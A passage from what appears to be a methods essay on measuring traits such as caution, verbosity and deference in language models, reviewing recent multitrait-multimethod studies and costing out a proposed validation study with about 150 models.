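The two accounts also suggest different responses if models turn out to have no broad trait of caution. Borsboom and colleagues' definition implies that no questionnaire could then validly measure it, however well written. Cronbach and Meehl would let researchers revise the construct, for example by splitting caution into refusals on dangerous topics and hedging on uncertain facts.

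Cronbach and Meehl add that the standard of comparison can be wrong. People first accepted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and now trust it over that sense. Contreras discarded the count of refusal phrases because it correlated negatively with human ratings, but that correlation alone could instead have been evidence against the ratings.

Causes are easier to test in language models than in people, because researchers can retrain a model and measure it again. They could train one copy of a model on cautious replies that contain no self-descriptions, and another on cautious self-descriptions alone. If caution causes the questionnaire scores, the first copy should report more caution. If self-description is separate from behavior, the second copy should report more caution but handle borderline requests as before. Betley and colleagues' risk-taking models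 suggest that training on behavior alone can change self-reports, at least when it changes behavior greatly.

### Matrices published since June 2026

The two-process study includes a partial matrix. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of their questionnaire with no wording in common. Scores on the same scale correlated at .84 between versions, compared with .27 for different scales. The models' scores were stable over eight months (.93). The scores therefore don't depend on particular sentences, but all three versions are self-reports.

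Discriminant validity looks worse in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which had 37 models stand in for human respondents in surveys about work. The paper divides the average correlation between items from two different scales by the average correlation between items within each scale. A ratio of .85 or more suggests that the two scales measure nearly the same thing. On average, 67 percent of the scale pairs failed this test, and for Mistral Large 3, 11 of 12 pairs failed. These models were simulating people, so the result is weak evidence about their own traits, but it shows that models can give plausible answers without distinguishing between the scales.

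*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's self-ratings on 464 traits are coherent. It predicts each rating from the other 463, using how traits go together in people's ratings of 2,000 characters, and correlates the predictions with the model's actual ratings. A model could do well on this test by knowing which traits usually go together, whether or not it has any of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to tests of ability, checking whether 56 benchmarks rank models more similarly when they are meant to measure the same concept.

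No study seems to have built a full matrix of models' own traits yet, with self-reports, observer ratings and behavior. Contreras's study comes closest, and its newest models include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Plausible but Not Valid* adds Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, but only as simulated respondents. Developers have since released newer assistants, whose self-reports could be more or less accurate.

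### A study that could decide between them

A decisive study needs at least three methods, because if it has only two and they disagree, researchers can't tell which is at fault. If observers' ratings match behavior and the questionnaire matches neither, the questionnaire is more likely to be at fault. The study also needs at least three traits. Researchers can't detect a halo effect with one trait, and with two they can't test whether the traits correlate in the same pattern under each method.

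Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be unrelated, because any correlation between them then suggests an effect of the measurement method. Caution, verbosity and deference to the user would be sensible choices if a pilot study confirms that models differ on all three. If models differed much less on one trait than on the others, that trait would look less valid. Campbell and Fiske considered this uneven variation a more serious problem than limited variation on every trait.

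The questionnaire should have two parts, one with statements from human inventories and one with matched questions, so that comparing them shows whether the human items are the problem. Half of the statements for each trait should be reverse-keyed, so that a tendency to agree isn't mistaken for a trait. In the newest instrument, by Plisiecki and colleagues, only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, and the scores still correlate at about .6 with a general tendency to agree. Adjusting for that tendency reduced the correlation between the two scales from .36 to .03 in their larger sample, although they measured the tendency with just four items.

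Tasks need the same balance. In a test of deference, the user should argue for "yes" in half of the dilemmas and "no" in the other half. A control condition should repeat the dilemmas without any objection, to measure how often the model's answers change at random.

To measure a trait from behavior, researchers should give each model about 100 different prompts, spread over several topics. That is enough to reveal a trait even if responses to single prompts correlate with each other at only .05. The correlation between topics would then show whether the tendency is general.

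Human raters and LLM judges should score answers to another 100 prompts per trait. If they scored the answers used for the behavioral measure, any accidental feature of those answers, such as an unusually long disclaimer, would affect both sets of scores and inflate their agreement. Each person should rate only one trait, to prevent a halo effect like the apparent one in Contreras's study. The human ratings are necessary because LLM judges may share assumptions with the models they rate. The judges should come from several developers and not rate their own developer's models.

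Researchers should run each questionnaire and task in a separate conversation, without personas and with unrelated neutral system prompts. Otherwise, agreement could come from the model's earlier answers or the wording of a shared prompt.

Measuring three traits with five methods (human inventories, matched questions, human raters, LLM judges and behavior) would produce 15 scores and 105 correlations, 30 of them between different measures of the same trait. One or two of those 30 would be significant by chance even if nothing were related, so researchers who reported only their best results could nearly always claim some convergence. They should publish every correlation with its reliabilities, along with each model's scores. Marsh and colleagues' extension of the Campbell-Fiske criteria would then allow formal comparisons that account for random error.

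Any factor analysis should also include a chance baseline. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the factors in a work-engagement questionnaire had an average similarity of .86 to the human ones, but random matches averaged .76.

### What the study would cost

The main constraint is the number of unrelated models. A study needs roughly 150 independent cases to distinguish a correlation of .40 from one of .10, but developers release models in families, whose members aren't independent. Suppose a study used 150 models, five from each of 30 families. If models in the same family correlate at .2 on both measures, the 150 models provide about as much information as 129 unrelated ones, and a 95 percent interval around .40 would run from .24 to .54. If they correlate at .7, the 150 models provide only about as much information as 51 unrelated ones, and the interval would run from about .14 to .61.

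Plisiecki and colleagues' data support the lower figure, since a model's series explained only 16 to 22 percent of the differences in scores. But their sample included models from both before and after post-training, which makes members of a series look less alike than they would if all were finished assistants. Models in the same series may also resemble each other more in behavior than in self-description.

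Human ratings would be the largest expense. Contreras paid raters US$2.50 per session to rate an average of six answers, or about 42 cents per answer. With a median of 37 ratings per model, reliability was .31 for verbosity and deference and .62 for guardedness. If each rating covers one trait and costs 42 cents, the Spearman-Brown formula can be used to estimate how many ratings 150 models would need for higher reliability and how much those ratings would cost.

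| Target reliability | Ratings per model, all three traits | Total ratings | Pay for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 281 | 42,000 | $18,000 |
| .70 | 437 | 66,000 | $27,000 |
| .80 | 750 | 112,000 | $47,000 |

A reliability of .70 is probably the best value. If the other measure were perfectly reliable, a true correlation of .40 would then appear as about .33. Raising the reliability to .80 would bring that to .36 and cost another $20,000. The cost estimates exclude platform fees and are rough because they start from reliabilities based on 25 models. They may be too high, since Contreras's raters saw different prompts for different models, and using the same prompts for every model should make the ratings more reliable.

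The work done by models is more manageable. Two hundred prompts for each of three traits would produce 90,000 answers from 150 models, plus the follow-up turns in the deference task. Three judges would add 135,000 ratings. If each part of the questionnaire had 60 statements and each model answered them ten times, the questionnaire would add 180,000 responses. The total is about 405,000 responses and ratings, compared with the 258,097 questionnaire responses that Contreras, an independent researcher, collected from 25 models.

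Most of the 150 models would have to be open-weight, and many would be small. Meyer and colleagues found more response bias in open models than in proprietary ones, so the overall results might understate how well leading assistants describe themselves. There are too few leading assistants for a separate matrix, but researchers could check whether they fall close to the trend for the other models.
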